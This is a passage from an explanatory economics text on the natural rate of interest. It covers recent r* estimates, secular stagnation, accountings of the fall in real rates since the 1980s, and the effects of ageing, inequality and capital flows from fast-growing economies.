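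### Recent estimates

The methods agree less about the period since the pandemic. In the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026), six American measures for the end of 2025 differ by more than two percentage points. A comparison by the Richmond Fed, which publishes the Lubik-Matthes estimate, found a similar spread in 2024. The table gives real rates and dates each one because the European figures are older than the American ones.

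| Measure | Date | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Holston-Laubach-Williams (St. Louis Fed) | end of 2025 | just under 1% | about 3 points either way, using the 2023 standard error |
| United States: inflation-linked bonds, ten years starting in ten years (St. Louis Fed) | end of 2025 | just over 3% | |
| United States: average of six measures (St. Louis Fed) | end of 2025 | 1.43% | just under 1% to just over 3% |
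| United States: median of Federal Reserve policymakers (St. Louis Fed) | March 2026 | 1.1% (3.1% minus 2% inflation) | |
| United States: three leading models (Richmond Fed) | mid-2024 | | 0.8% to 2.6% |
| Euro area: Holston-Laubach-Williams (Holston and colleagues) | early 2023 | 0.2% | about 10 points either way |
| Euro area: real yields five to ten years ahead (Holston and colleagues) | early 2023 | 0.6% | |

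The gap between model estimates and market yields matters for judging whether r* has risen. The 2023 paper estimated that US r* was 0.3 percentage points lower in early 2023 than in 2019, although real yields had risen by 0.8 points. According to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*, later work co-authored by Williams estimated that r* rose between 2019 and 2024, by a quarter of a point using the Holston-Laubach-Williams model and by half a point using the older one.

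In a 2025 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, Sophia Cho and Williams tested whether market-based measures help predict real interest rates. They found that these measures added no information beyond what the models already provided, and concluded that r* is probably still low. Williams helped create those models, and there have been few separate long-run forecasts to test since inflation-linked bonds began in the 1990s. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 3% bond yield as a direct measure of r*.

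Definitions account for some of the disagreement. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* estimates a rate that responds to shocks less persistent than those that move r* in the Laubach-Williams model. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve's policy rate was 3.50% to 3.75%. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that this was about half a percentage point above policymakers' own long-run estimates of neutral, but below the medium-run estimate. Whether policy appeared to be restraining or stimulating the economy therefore depended on the definition of neutral.

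### What would happen to r* if growth increased?

If American trend growth rose by one percentage point, the 2023 version of the model would raise r* by about 1.1 points once the filter's estimate of trend growth reflected the change. Because the equation assumes this response, a higher published r* would not be independent evidence that faster growth raises real rates. An unchanged z would be more informative if output and inflation also remained stable at the higher real rate, because that would mean the neutral rate had risen by roughly as much as the equation assumes.

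The late 1990s are the closest example in the data. Wolman (2026), in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, recounts that Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, argued at the time that a sustained increase in productivity growth required higher real interest rates. In Laubach and Williams's 2001 estimates, r* rose from 1.3% at the end of 1992 to 3.1% at the end of 2000. Trend growth rose by only about 0.4 points from its low in 1991, so it explains roughly half a point of the increase, and the other 1.3 points came from z, the component of r* not tied to trend growth.

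Some of that increase in z could still have come from expected growth, because the model's g is only the current trend in output. If people expect a new technology to make them richer in ten years, they may spend more today, before potential output has accelerated. Output would then be stronger than the model predicted at the existing real rate, and the filter would raise z because g would not yet have changed. Higher public borrowing could produce the same pattern, so the model could detect a rise in r* but not whether expected growth caused it.

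## How much of the fall in real rates after the 1980s is put down to slower growth?

Economists have attributed anything from less than a tenth to about half of the fall to slower growth. They disagree so much because they study different countries and years, and because most assume rather than measure how strongly real rates respond to growth. The case that slower growth lowered real rates is stronger for the years after 2008 than for the two decades before.

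### How far did real rates fall?

*Are Low Real Interest Rates Here to Stay?* (Rachel and Smith, 2017) estimates that long-term real rates fell by about 450 basis points between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Rachel and Smith measure the world real rate as the average yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds in the G7 countries except Italy, extended back to 1980 using British nominal yields and inflation. They measure the fall from the 1980s average rather than from the peak of about 6% early in that decade, because they think the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation caused the peak.

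Barrett and colleagues applied the Holston-Laubach-Williams model to six advanced economies and found that the neutral rate fell by a little over two percentage points in most of them between the late 1970s and the late 2010s. Actual real rates fell further, which they suggest was partly because monetary policy was unusually tight at the start of the 1980s. In every country except Japan, the neutral rate fell by more than the slowdown in the country's own growth would explain.

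Cesa-Bianchi, Harrison and Sajedi (2023) estimated that the common trend in real rates across 31 high-income countries fell from about 2.5% around 1980 to zero just before the pandemic. If slower growth lowered rates by one percentage point, it would account for 22% of the fall that Rachel and Smith found but 40% of this one.

### Secular stagnation

The low rates after 2008 revived a theory from the Great Depression. In 1938 Alvin Hansen, then president of the American Economic Association, warned of "secular stagnation", a long period in which investment is too weak to employ everyone. Slower population growth was central to his argument, because firms with fewer new workers and customers need less new capital. The prediction failed, as a baby boom and a quarter of a century of fast growth followed the Second World War.

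Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, revived the idea in 2013. In his version, people want to save more than firms want to invest unless the real rate is very low or negative, and the central bank may be unable to lower it far enough. Suppose people expect 2% inflation and the nominal rate cannot go below zero. The real rate then cannot go below −2%. If full employment requires a real rate of −3%, spending will remain too weak even with the nominal rate at zero.

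Eggertsson and Mehrotra's *A model of secular stagnation* sets out conditions under which this could last indefinitely. In their model, rising inequality, slower population growth and tighter limits on borrowing all lower the equilibrium rate. Paying down debt lowers it further. Young people who borrow less reach middle age with less to repay, so they save more, and the rate does not recover when the tightening ends.

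Robert Gordon also predicted stagnation, but blamed supply. He expected American growth to slow because education levels were no longer rising as fast, inequality was growing and the government would have to repair its finances. Such an economy can have full employment and still grow slowly. Real rates would be low because people expect little growth, as in the Ramsey rule.

Data on growth and interest rates alone can't easily separate the two theories, since both predict that slow growth and low real rates will occur together. In Gordon's theory slow growth lowers the real rate, while in Summers's weak demand can cause both, and a long slump may also reduce potential output as firms put off investment and workers lose skills. The estimates described below treat slower growth as a separate cause of low rates, so they could attribute some of the effect of weak demand to growth.

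Hamilton and colleagues thought Summers had mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent change. They found little evidence of chronically weak demand before 2008 and blamed the slow recovery on a glut of houses, government budget cuts, and debt reduction by households and banks. These obstacles had faded by early 2014, and American growth then rose well above its potential rate. They expected the equilibrium rate to be between 1% and 2%, although their own statistical model forecast about 0.5%.

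The lower forecast was closer. When Hamilton and colleagues wrote in early 2015, bond prices implied that the Federal Reserve's nominal rate would peak below 2.5%. It stopped raising rates in December 2018 with a target range of 2.25% to 2.5%, or about half a percent in real terms. The obstacles they had listed had disappeared long before then, so something else was keeping rates low. But this was not secular stagnation in the strict sense, because unemployment was below 4% and the real rate was slightly positive.

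Rates rose sharply in 2022, and economists who had taken secular stagnation seriously then disagreed about its future. Early in 2023, Summers did not expect the era of very low rates to return. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought real rates would fall back after central banks had dealt with inflation.

### What the accountings attribute to each cause

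Several groups have tried to divide the fall among its possible causes. Rachel and Smith estimated how much each cause shifted the world's growth, saving or investment, and converted the shifts into changes in the real rate. Platzer and Peruffo (2023), in *Secular Drivers of the Natural Rate of Interest in the United States*, built an overlapping-generations model with 74 age groups and calculated r* in different years. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used a simpler overlapping-generations model and treated their 31 countries as one economy.

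The table gives changes in basis points. A minus sign means that the cause lowered the real rate.

| Cause | Rachel and Smith: world, 1980s to mid-2010s | Platzer and Peruffo: US, 1985–2015 | Platzer and Peruffo: US, 1965–2015 | Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues: 31 countries, early 1970s to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | −100 (−50 to −150) | −13 | −144 | one of two main causes |
| Ageing and other population change | −90 | −51 | −72 | one of two main causes (longer lives) |
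| Inequality | −45 | −54 | −96 | not included |
| Lower share of income going to workers | not included | −24 | −60 | not included |
| Foreign saving | −25 | −36 | −36 | not included |
| Cheaper capital goods | −50 | not included | not included | small |
| Less public investment | −20 | not included | not included | not included |
| Wider gap between safe rates and the return on capital | −70 | not included | not included | not included |
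| Medical costs in old age | not included | −16 | −21 | not included |
| Government consumption | not included | −12 | −16 | not included |
| Public debt | not included | +39 | +29 | negligible |
| Interactions or unexplained | −50 | +6 | −10 | |
| **Total** | **−450** | **−161** | **−426** | **about −325** |

The growth row covers different things in different columns. Rachel and Smith include slower growth of the labour force, which accounts for about 25 of their 100 basis points. The other two include only productivity growth and count population growth as a demographic change.

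The estimates also depend on which causes the models leave out. Platzer and Peruffo say that a scarcity of safe assets could be an important influence on r*, but including it would have made their model too hard to solve. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues leave out rising inequality, risk and profit margins, which they expect would have lowered the world rate further. Their model already gives a rate of −0.75% at the end of the period, below their statistical estimate of zero. Adding those influences would widen the gap, unless others such as later retirement offset them, so the model may exaggerate the effect of the causes it includes.

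Platzer and Peruffo were partly responding to Rachel and Summers, who in 2019 used two separate models to account for the fall in real rates. One model had three generations but no inequality within them, and the other had unequal earnings but no generations. Platzer and Peruffo argue that a single model is better because each cause of the fall can change the effect of the others.

### Why the starting year matters

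In Platzer and Peruffo's model, slower productivity growth accounts for 34% of the fall in r* since 1965, but only 8% of the fall since 1985. The shares differ because American productivity growth slowed until the mid-1980s, sped up in the 1990s and slowed again after 2005. The table compares each starting year with 2015, when their smoothed measure of productivity growth was 0.70%.

| Starting year | Productivity growth in that year | Fall in r* by 2015 (basis points) | Due to productivity | Share |
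|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2.47% | 426 | 144 | 34% |
| 1975 | 1.74% | 314 | 75 | 24% |
| 1985 | 1.02% | 161 | 13 | 8% |
| 1995 | 1.61% | 176 | 61 | 35% |
| 2005 | 1.51% | 110 | 54 | 49% |

Productivity therefore appears to have hardly mattered if the fall is measured from the 1980s, but to have been a major cause if it is measured from ten years later. Holston, Laubach and Williams attribute about half of the fall to slower growth, measuring from 1990 and using growth in total output instead of productivity.

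The shares also change with the design of the model. In the first version of the paper, *Secular Drivers of the Natural Rate of Interest in the United States* (2022), productivity accounted for 45% of the fall in r* between 1975 and 2015 (100 of 220 basis points). In the 2023 version, it accounts for 24% of the fall over the same years (75 of 314 basis points).

The results depend heavily on how much more rich people are assumed to save. In the main version of the model, a household whose lasting income is 10% higher consumes about 7% more, which matches American survey data. Rising inequality then lowers r* by shifting income toward people who save much of it. When Platzer and Peruffo replaced this with a standard assumption under which the household consumes about 9% more, the contribution of inequality since 1965 fell from 96 basis points to 23. The contribution of productivity fell much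 less, from 144 to 122, and because the total fall in r* shrank to 263 basis points, productivity's share rose from 34% to 46%. Growth can therefore have a large share in a model just because the estimated effect of another cause is too small.

### How economists calculate the growth share

Economists calculate growth's contribution by multiplying the estimated fall in growth by the sensitivity of the real rate to growth. In the Ramsey rule, this sensitivity is 1/σ. More detailed models have no single sensitivity, but the calculation is similar. In Platzer and Peruffo's decade-by-decade results, each percentage point of slower productivity growth lowers r* by roughly 0.7 to 0.95 percentage points.

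Rachel and Smith expected world growth to slow by one percentage point over the following decade. Half of the slowdown would come from slower labour force growth and half from slower productivity growth in the most advanced economies. They used the United States as a guide to those economies.

The half-point fall in growth from productivity lowers the real rate by 50 basis points if σ is 1, which is 11% of the total fall of 450. If σ is 0.5, it lowers the rate by 100 basis points, or 22% of the total. Growth's contribution doubles even though growth and interest rates are the same in both cases. Rachel and Smith cite a review of published estimates that puts the worldwide average of σ at about 0.5, but they use the range from 0.5 to 1.

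The sensitivity of real rates to labour-force growth is even less certain, because standard growth models give different values for it. Rachel and Smith took a range of zero to one, so the half-point fall in labour-force growth lowers the rate by 0 to 50 basis points. Adding the two parts gives their total range of 50 to 150 basis points, and they report the midpoint, 100.

At σ = 2, the top of the usual range, the half point of the slowdown that came from productivity would lower the real rate by only 25 basis points. The survey data of Chow and colleagues give a slope of about one half, so the whole one-point slowdown would lower the rate by about 50 basis points, or 11% of the fall.

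### Had growth slowed at all?

Rachel and Smith based their calculation on a forecast slowdown in growth. World growth had been fairly steady, averaging 3% to 4% a year, and was about the same in 2015 as in 1980. Slower labour-force growth had reduced it by 0.8 points and slower American productivity growth by another 0.2, but poorer countries had added a full point by catching up with richer ones.

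The same sensitivities give a very different result for these past changes. The 0.8-point rise in productivity growth, including catch-up, should have raised the real rate by 80 to 160 basis points, and the 0.8-point fall in labour-force growth should have lowered it by 0 to 80. Together, they should have left the rate unchanged or raised it by as much as 160 basis points. This probably overstates the upward effect, because much of the catch-up took place in countries that saved a large part of their new income and were only partly open to foreign capital. Even so, changes in actual world growth seem unlikely to have caused the fall before 2008.

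Rachel and Smith attribute 100 basis points of the fall in real rates to slower growth. They place almost all of that effect after 2008, when they think the financial crisis made investors reconsider the outlook. The International Monetary Fund and private forecasters did lower their medium-term growth forecasts by about one percentage point after 2008, which is close to the slowdown Rachel and Smith expected.

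Gordon estimated that obstacles to American growth could reduce it by up to one percentage point. Rachel and Smith accepted his argument about education but thought his estimates for inequality and government budgets were too high, so they used half a point in their forecast. With Gordon's full figure, slower growth would account for 100 to 250 basis points of the fall in real rates, and the midpoint would rise from 22% to 39% of the total fall.

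### Measuring the other causes

The share of the fall attributed to growth also depends on the estimated effects of other factors, which are just as uncertain. To estimate the effect of ageing, Rachel and Smith started with the proportion of the world's population outside working age, which fell from about 50% to 42% over thirty years. Across countries, a proportion one percentage point lower is associated with national saving that is higher by about half a percent of GDP. The eight-point fall therefore implies extra desired saving of 4% of GDP.

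To convert this into a change in the real interest rate, they needed to know how strongly saving and investment respond to the rate. For saving they used an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that a 10% rise in the real rate (say from 5% to 5.5%) increases saving by 5%. This was the average of ten studies, whose results ranged from 0 to 1.8. For investment they used −0.7. With these elasticities, the extra saving lowers the real rate by 90 basis points.

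If saving did not respond to the rate at all, the same shift would lower the rate by roughly 155 basis points. With the highest of the ten estimates of that response, the fall would be only about 45 basis points. The estimates for inequality and foreign saving would change in the same proportion. The 100 basis points attributed to growth would not change, because Rachel and Smith calculated them with a different formula and then added the two sets of results.

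That addition could count some effects twice, since fewer births eventually slow the growth of the labour force and also change how much people save. Rachel and Smith argue that the overlap is small because a rise in desired saving should lower interest rates without reducing growth, as long as rates are free to fall. They acknowledge that they have no complete model to prove this.

Models such as Platzer and Peruffo's avoid adding up separate formulas, but they need assumptions about what people expect. Platzer and Peruffo compare economies that have fully adjusted to the conditions of each year, as if the productivity growth of 1965 or 2015 would last forever. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead assume that people revise their beliefs about long-run trends only partly in each five-year period. Their assumption is more realistic, since forecasters have repeatedly misjudged slow changes in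 productivity and population, but nobody knows how quickly investors revised their beliefs.

### Why can growth have a large share when the correlations are weak?

In all of these models, slower growth lowers the real rate, so the accountings can estimate the size of the effect but not test whether it exists. A test would require a model to predict something that could turn out false, such as the total fall in real rates or its timing.

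Matching the total fall in r* is a weak test of a model. Platzer and Peruffo chose their model's settings to fit the economy in 2015, so a realistic fall since 1965 was not guaranteed. The model produced a fall of 4.26 percentage points, close to the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate. But estimates of r* are so imprecise that many other totals would also have been acceptable, and different mixtures of causes can produce the same total.

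The model does less well at matching the timing of the fall. In the model, r* fell by about 2.6 points between 1965 and 1985, and slower productivity growth caused about half of that, but actual real rates rose between those years. Monetary policy, which the model deliberately leaves out, could explain the difference, because real rates were very low in the inflationary 1970s and very high in the early 1980s. If so, slower growth could have had a large effect that policy hid in the data, but the data from those years then don't support such an effect either.

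Over the next decade, from 1985 to 1995, productivity growth rose by 0.6 percentage points, which raised r* in the model by about 50 basis points. Inequality lowered it by 34, and several smaller influences also changed, so r* rose by only 15 basis points on net. Actual long-term rates fell. Productivity growth and interest rates can therefore move in opposite directions even if the model is right that faster growth raises r*.

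The accountings do not contradict the weak correlations in the long historical series, because an accounting estimates how much growth would have changed real rates if the assumed sensitivity is right, while a correlation also reflects everything else that happened. But the American series make it unlikely that growth caused half of all the variation in real rates over more than a century, so a share of half is more believable for one period, such as 2005 to 2015, than as a general rule.

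The same assumptions affect forecasts. Platzer and Peruffo calculate only a 3% chance that r* will be more than half a point above its 2020 level by 2050. Their simulations centre long-run productivity growth on its 2015 value, with a standard deviation of half the change between 1995 and 2015, or about 0.45 points. A return to the productivity growth of 1965 would be about four standard deviations from the centre, so it almost never occurs in the simulations, even though growth was that fast within living memory. The 3% is therefore the chance of higher rates if growth stays slow, and is not evidence that faster growth would fail to raise them.

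The correlations and surveys deserve more weight than the models on how sensitive real rates are to growth, because the models mostly assume that sensitivity. The accountings are more useful for showing how much growth, or expected growth, changed. Together, these sources suggest that slower growth accounts for perhaps 50 to 100 of the 450 basis points by which world real rates have fallen since the 1980s, with nearly all of that effect coming after 2008. The contribution could be larger if σ is as low as 0.5 and investors became as pessimistic as Gordon. Even then, most of the fall, including almost all of it before the financial crisis, must have had other causes.

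## How does population ageing change real rates?

Population ageing has probably lowered real rates by about one percentage point since the mid-twentieth century, although estimates range from less than one point to more than three. Most recent models predict that ageing will lower rates further, but some prominent economists expect it to raise them again. Ageing also slows workforce growth, and therefore GDP growth, so GDP growth and real rates can fall together even if productivity has no effect on rates.

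### Longer lives and fewer children

Populations age because people live longer and have fewer children. Carvalho, Ferrero and Nechio (2016), in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates*, separate three effects on the real rate:

- Longer lives lower it, because people who expect more years of retirement save more while they work.
- Slower growth of the workforce lowers it, because there is more capital for each worker, so extra capital earns less and firms want less of it.
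- A larger share of retired people eventually raises it, because retirees save less than workers.

A simple example shows how strong the first effect could be. Suppose someone works for 45 years before retiring, earns no interest on savings and wants to spend the same amount every year. If retirement lasts ten years, 45 years of earnings have to cover 55 years of spending, so the person saves 10/55 of them, or 18%. If expected retirement lengthens to 26 years, the share rises to 26/71, or 37%. Carvalho and colleagues use these retirement lengths for the average developed country in 1990 and 2100. When all workers try to save twice as much, the real rate must fall until firms want the extra capital or workers give up some of the extra saving.

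In the example, if there are equal numbers of people at every age, retirees spend as much as workers save, so total saving is zero however long retirement lasts. But total wealth equals the economy's yearly earnings multiplied by half the length of retirement, so it rises from 5 times yearly earnings to 13 times as retirement lengthens from 10 years to 26. Real households adjust much less, because they have public pensions and can retire later. Still, an older population can want to hold far more wealth than a younger one without saving more, which makes the effect of retirees easy to misjudge.

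### How large is the effect?

Carvalho and colleagues built a model in which workers have a fixed chance of retiring each year and retirees live longer over time. The number of retirees per 100 workers rises from 21 in 1990 towards 58 in 2100, and yearly population growth falls from 0.55% to almost zero. Productivity growth stays at 1%, so it cannot explain any change in rates. The model's real rate falls from 4% in 1990 to about 2.5% in 2014, which is about a third of the actual decline. It then falls to 2% over the next forty years.

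Longer lives cause most of this fall. Slower population growth matters little, because it raises both capital per worker and the share of retirees, which have opposite effects on the rate.

In the model, three quarters of the fall in real rates happens by 2014, although most of the ageing comes later. This timing depends on the strong assumption that people learn in 1990 how long everyone will live over the next century and start saving at once. If real households noticed more slowly, ageing had lowered rates by less in 2014 than the model implies, and more of its effect is still to come.

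Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*, start instead from household surveys in 25 countries. They keep average wealth and earnings at each age at their levels from about 2016 and change only the number of people of each age, following United Nations projections. Older people own more and earn less, so the wealth households want to hold rises relative to GDP. By 2100 the increase averages 31.7 log points, or about 37%, and ranges from 17 log points in Sweden to 56 in India.

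The return on wealth then has to fall until households want no more assets than exist. In the August 2025 revision, a fall of one percentage point reduces the wealth households want by about 21 log points and increases the supply of assets by about 8, because firms use more capital. The change in the return is therefore:

−31.7 / (21.2 + 8.3) = −1.07 percentage points

This calculation sets σ at 0.5. If σ is lower, households respond less to the return, so the return has to fall further. With σ between 0.25 and 1, and a range of assumptions about how easily firms can replace workers with capital, the fall is between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points.

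Auclert and colleagues also simulated a richer model with bequests, longer lives, later retirement and changes in taxes and pensions, in which the return falls by 1.24 points. Letting people anticipate their longer lives adds only 0.02 points to the fall, whereas in the model of Carvalho and colleagues longer life is the main cause. Part of the difference arises because Auclert and colleagues count the additional old people that longer lives produce as a change in the age mix. The rest arises because the richer model assumes that old people keep most of their wealth for their heirs, so a longer life only postpones the bequest. This assumption is based on surveys showing that old people spend little of their wealth.

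These figures are for the average return on all private wealth. The safe rate could fall more than this average, because older households prefer safer assets. When Auclert and colleagues allowed for this preference, the average return fell by 1.12 percentage points and the gap between risky and safe returns grew by 0.37 points, which implies that the safe rate fell by about 1.4 points.

Auclert and colleagues also compared two earlier models of the period from 1970 to 2015. Ageing lowered the real rate by less than one percentage point in the model by Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido, and by more than three points in a quantitative version of the secular stagnation model by Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins. The estimates differ mainly because the effect of the changing age mix is about three times as large in the second model as in the data, so the second estimate deserves little weight.

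| Model | Rate | Effect so far (percentage points) | Effect to come (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | real rate, average developed country | −1.5 (1990–2014) | −0.5 over forty years |
| Gagnon, Johannsen and López-Salido | real rate | less than 1 point down (1970–2015) | further fall |
| Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins | real rate | more than 3 points down (1970–2015) | |
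| Auclert and colleagues | average return on wealth, 25 countries | −1.1 (1950–2016) | −1.1 to −1.2 (2016–2100) |

Like the accounting exercises for slower growth, these models assume the effect whose size they estimate. A better test is whether fast-ageing countries have built up foreign assets, as they should if their residents want to hold more wealth than their own economies can supply. Auclert and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in foreign assets, which should have a slope of 1 if the predictions are right. For 17 countries between 1970 and 2015, the slope was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.38, which is consistent with both the prediction and no effect. For 23 countries from 1993, it was 1.19, with a standard error of 0.45. These results moderately support the mechanism, but not any particular estimate of its effect on the world interest rate.

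### Will retirees push rates back up?

In *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020), Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan forecast that ageing will raise interest rates. Large generations saved heavily in middle age and will spend those savings as they retire. There will be more consumers relative to producers, which will also raise inflation. Goodhart and Pradhan accept that investment will weaken too, but expect it to fall more slowly than saving, partly because firms short of workers will invest in automation. Lawrence Summers made a similar argument about saving in 2023.

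Auclert and colleagues agree that saving will fall. Their own calculation shows a lower saving rate by 2100 in every one of the 25 countries except Germany. But an economy with a slowly growing workforce also needs less new capital each year. In the long run, the saving needed to keep wealth at a constant multiple of GDP is:

saving / GDP = growth × (wealth / GDP)

Suppose wealth is 4.5 times GDP and the economy grows by 3% a year, so net saving is 13.5% of GDP. Ageing lowers growth to 2% and, at the old interest rate, raises the wealth households want to 5 times GDP. Saving falls to 10% of GDP, as Goodhart and Pradhan expect. But keeping the supply of assets at 4.5 times GDP now requires saving of only 9% of GDP, so there is still too much saving and the real rate has to fall.

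The reply depends on old people holding on to their wealth. This seems to have weakened in the United States, where households headed by someone aged 65 to 74 saved about 10% of their income between 1963 and 1982 but less than 1% between 1995 and 2019. Even so, they were not running down their wealth on average, and large capital gains had made many of them richer. The reply is less complete on automation because, in the models of Auclert and colleagues, firms use more capital per worker only in response to a lower interest rate. The models therefore cannot show what would happen if a shortage of workers led firms to invest much more.

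Government policy could matter more than retirees' spending. In the richer model, the return falls by 1.49 percentage points if governments cover the cost of ageing only by cutting pensions, because workers then save more for retirement. It falls by 0.96 points if governments only raise taxes, which leaves workers with less to save. Both cases assume that public debt does not rise relative to GDP.

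Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, drop that assumption for the United States. They project that ageing will increase demand for American assets by 220% of GDP between 2024 and 2100. But if taxes and benefits stay at current levels, the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older people, will rise from 11% of GDP to nearly 20%. Borrowing to cover the deficits would add almost 500% of GDP to government debt and eventually raise real rates.

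Other recent studies also predict that ageing itself will keep lowering rates. In *Demographics and Real Interest Rates Across Countries and Over Time*, Carvalho, Ferrero and colleagues (2025) combine a model with cross-country data and find that a country's own age structure helps explain its real rate even after they allow for global influences. Rachel (2025) traces r* since 1970 with a simpler life-cycle model of saving. According to *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, this model may exaggerate the effects of changes in saving.

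Ageing changes real rates slowly. A fall of 1.07 percentage points over 84 years is about 0.13 points a decade. American long-term real rates have risen much too fast since the pandemic for ageing to be the main cause, so the rise doesn't confirm Goodhart and Pradhan's forecast or refute the models that predict lower rates.

### Ageing or inequality?

Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021), in *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, argue that rising income inequality lowered r* in the United States and that the ageing of the baby boomers, born between 1945 and 1964, did not. Under both explanations, income shifted toward people who save a lot. They compared the explanations by using household surveys from 1950 to 2019 to estimate how much each group saves and how its share of national income changed.

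They divided each ten-year birth cohort into income groups to compare rich and poor people of about the same age. The top 10% of each cohort saved 21% of their income on average, the next 40% saved 8% and the bottom half 1%. Differences by age were smaller. People aged 45 to 54, for example, saved only about six percentage points more than those under 35.

Next they multiplied each group's saving rate in 1963–82 by the change in its income share from then to 1995–2019. The top 10% had saved 25% of their income, and their share rose by 11.8 percentage points, so they should have saved an extra 3% of national income. Net of the smaller declines for everyone else, the shift toward the rich should have raised saving by 2.4% of national income. The same calculation for age groups gives an increase of only 0.6%.

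The timing of the fall in r* also fits inequality better than ageing. The income share of the top 10% rose steadily from the 1980s while r* fell. The share going to households aged 45 to 64 fell until the mid-1990s, rose until 2010 and then fell again. In simple regressions, inequality accounts for 74% of the variation in r*, and the income share of 45- to 64-year-olds accounts for 4%.

The 74% is weak evidence, since it comes from 17 survey years in which one series mostly rose and the other mostly fell. The comparison of 2.4% with 0.6% is more convincing, because it uses differences between households as well as trends. But it tests only whether the baby boomers' passage through middle age raised saving. Mian and colleagues acknowledge that longer lives and weaker investment are separate and probably more important channels.

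The bottom 90% of American households saved less after the 1980s, although most people could expect to live longer. This is a difficulty for the idea that longer lives increased saving. Consumption smoothing faces a similar problem. If slower expected growth had made people save more, the pattern of saving would imply that the rich had become pessimistic about their future incomes and everyone else had become optimistic. That is hard to believe, because the rich were gaining income share.

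However, their own reasoning weakens both objections. They point out that if one group saves more, and investment, government borrowing and lending abroad do not absorb the extra saving, the real rate falls until other households save less. The actual saving of the bottom 90% therefore does not show how much they would have wanted to save at the old interest rate.

Mian and colleagues also object to calculations based on wealth at each age, such as those of Auclert and colleagues. Older Americans are much wealthier relative to the young than they were fifty years ago, mainly because house and share prices rose. If falling interest rates caused some of those gains, the calculation treats a result of low rates as one of their causes. Auclert and colleagues tested this with American surveys from before 1989 and found that the effect of ageing on desired wealth was half to two thirds as large.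 If the same were true everywhere, the predicted fall in returns by 2100 would be 0.5 to 0.7 points instead of 1.07.

Ageing and inequality could both have lowered rates. Straub also co-wrote *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, which confirms that inequality raised demand for assets but finds that ageing raised it strongly too. It attributes the disagreement about ageing to earlier work's focus on saving instead of wealth, and it criticizes forecasts that retirees will raise rates for the same reason.

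### Why ageing confuses tests of the growth link

Ageing slows GDP growth by slowing growth in hours worked, and it also lowers real rates. Suppose an economy's workforce grows by 1.5% a year in one period and 0.5% in the next, while productivity grows by 1.5% in both. GDP growth falls from 3% to 2%. If ageing also lowers the real rate from 3% to 2%, a researcher will find that rates move one for one with growth, but the data can't show how rates respond to productivity growth, because it didn't change.

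When growth in hours and growth in productivity both vary and are unrelated to each other, the slope that a researcher estimates for GDP growth is a weighted average:

slope for GDP = (slope for hours × H + slope for productivity × P) / (H + P)

Here H and P are the variances of growth in hours and in productivity. If the two variances are equal, a slope of 1 for hours and 0 for productivity gives a slope of 0.5 for GDP. Chow and colleagues found a similar slope in survey data, so their result alone cannot show that faster technical progress raises real rates. Their estimates from changes in forecasts are less exposed to this problem than their comparisons of levels. Demographers can predict the size of the workforce years ahead, so most revisions to growth forecasts probably concern productivity.

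Using GDP per person removes only part of the problem. If the share of people who work falls from 50% to 45% over twenty years, GDP per person grows about half a percentage point a year more slowly, even with no change in productivity growth. Longer lives are a separate problem because they can lower real rates by leading people to save more, even if growth doesn't change.

Ageing can also hide the effect of productivity growth on real rates, by lowering rates while productivity growth speeds up. This may have happened in the United States between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, and it could help explain why Lunsford and West found that real rates rose and fell with hours worked but not with productivity. They also found that real rates were lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, as theory predicts, because people do most of their saving at those ages.

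In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, as in simpler overlapping-generations models, slower productivity growth and slower population growth raise the demand for assets in the same way. Both make the young poorer or fewer relative to the old, who own most of the wealth. When productivity growth slows by one percentage point, household demand for assets rises by 56% of GDP. Given the paper's estimates of how asset demand and supply respond to the return, this lowers the return by roughly half a percentage point.

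That half point excludes consumption smoothing. In the model, faster growth makes each generation richer than the last but does not make anyone's own income rise faster over a career, so nobody saves less because they expect a higher income later. If people do save less for that reason, productivity growth would have a larger effect on real rates.

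## Why did saving from fast-growing economies and demand for safe assets push real rates down?

Fast-growing economies in Asia and elsewhere helped lower real rates in the rest of the world because they saved more than they invested and lent the difference abroad. Under consumption smoothing, people in a fast-growing country should instead save little, and its firms should attract foreign money. Much of the lending went into government bonds, which investors also wanted for their safety. That demand lowered the yields economists use to measure real rates, while the return on business capital hardly fell. Part of the decline in real rates may therefore have been unrelated to expected growth.

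### Capital that flows to slow-growing countries

Between 1980 and 2000, output per worker grew by 5.4% a year in South Korea and fell by 1.3% a year in Madagascar. Korea received almost no net capital from abroad in those years, while Madagascar received an average of 6% of its output. *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (Gourinchas and Jeanne, 2007) found the same pattern across 69 developing countries and named it the allocation puzzle.

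They used a version of the Ramsey model to calculate how much each country should have borrowed at a given world interest rate. In developing Asia, productivity in 2000 was on average 19% higher than it would have been if it had grown at the American pace since 1980. These countries therefore needed about 19% more capital and should have borrowed to buy it. Their people should also have borrowed to smooth their consumption.

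Investment alone should have brought the average Asian country capital inflows worth 81% of its 1980 output, but it borrowed only 12.5%. African countries had more capital in 1980 than their productivity justified and then fell further behind. Even ignoring any change in saving, they should have sent about 70% of their 1980 output abroad, but they received more than 40%.

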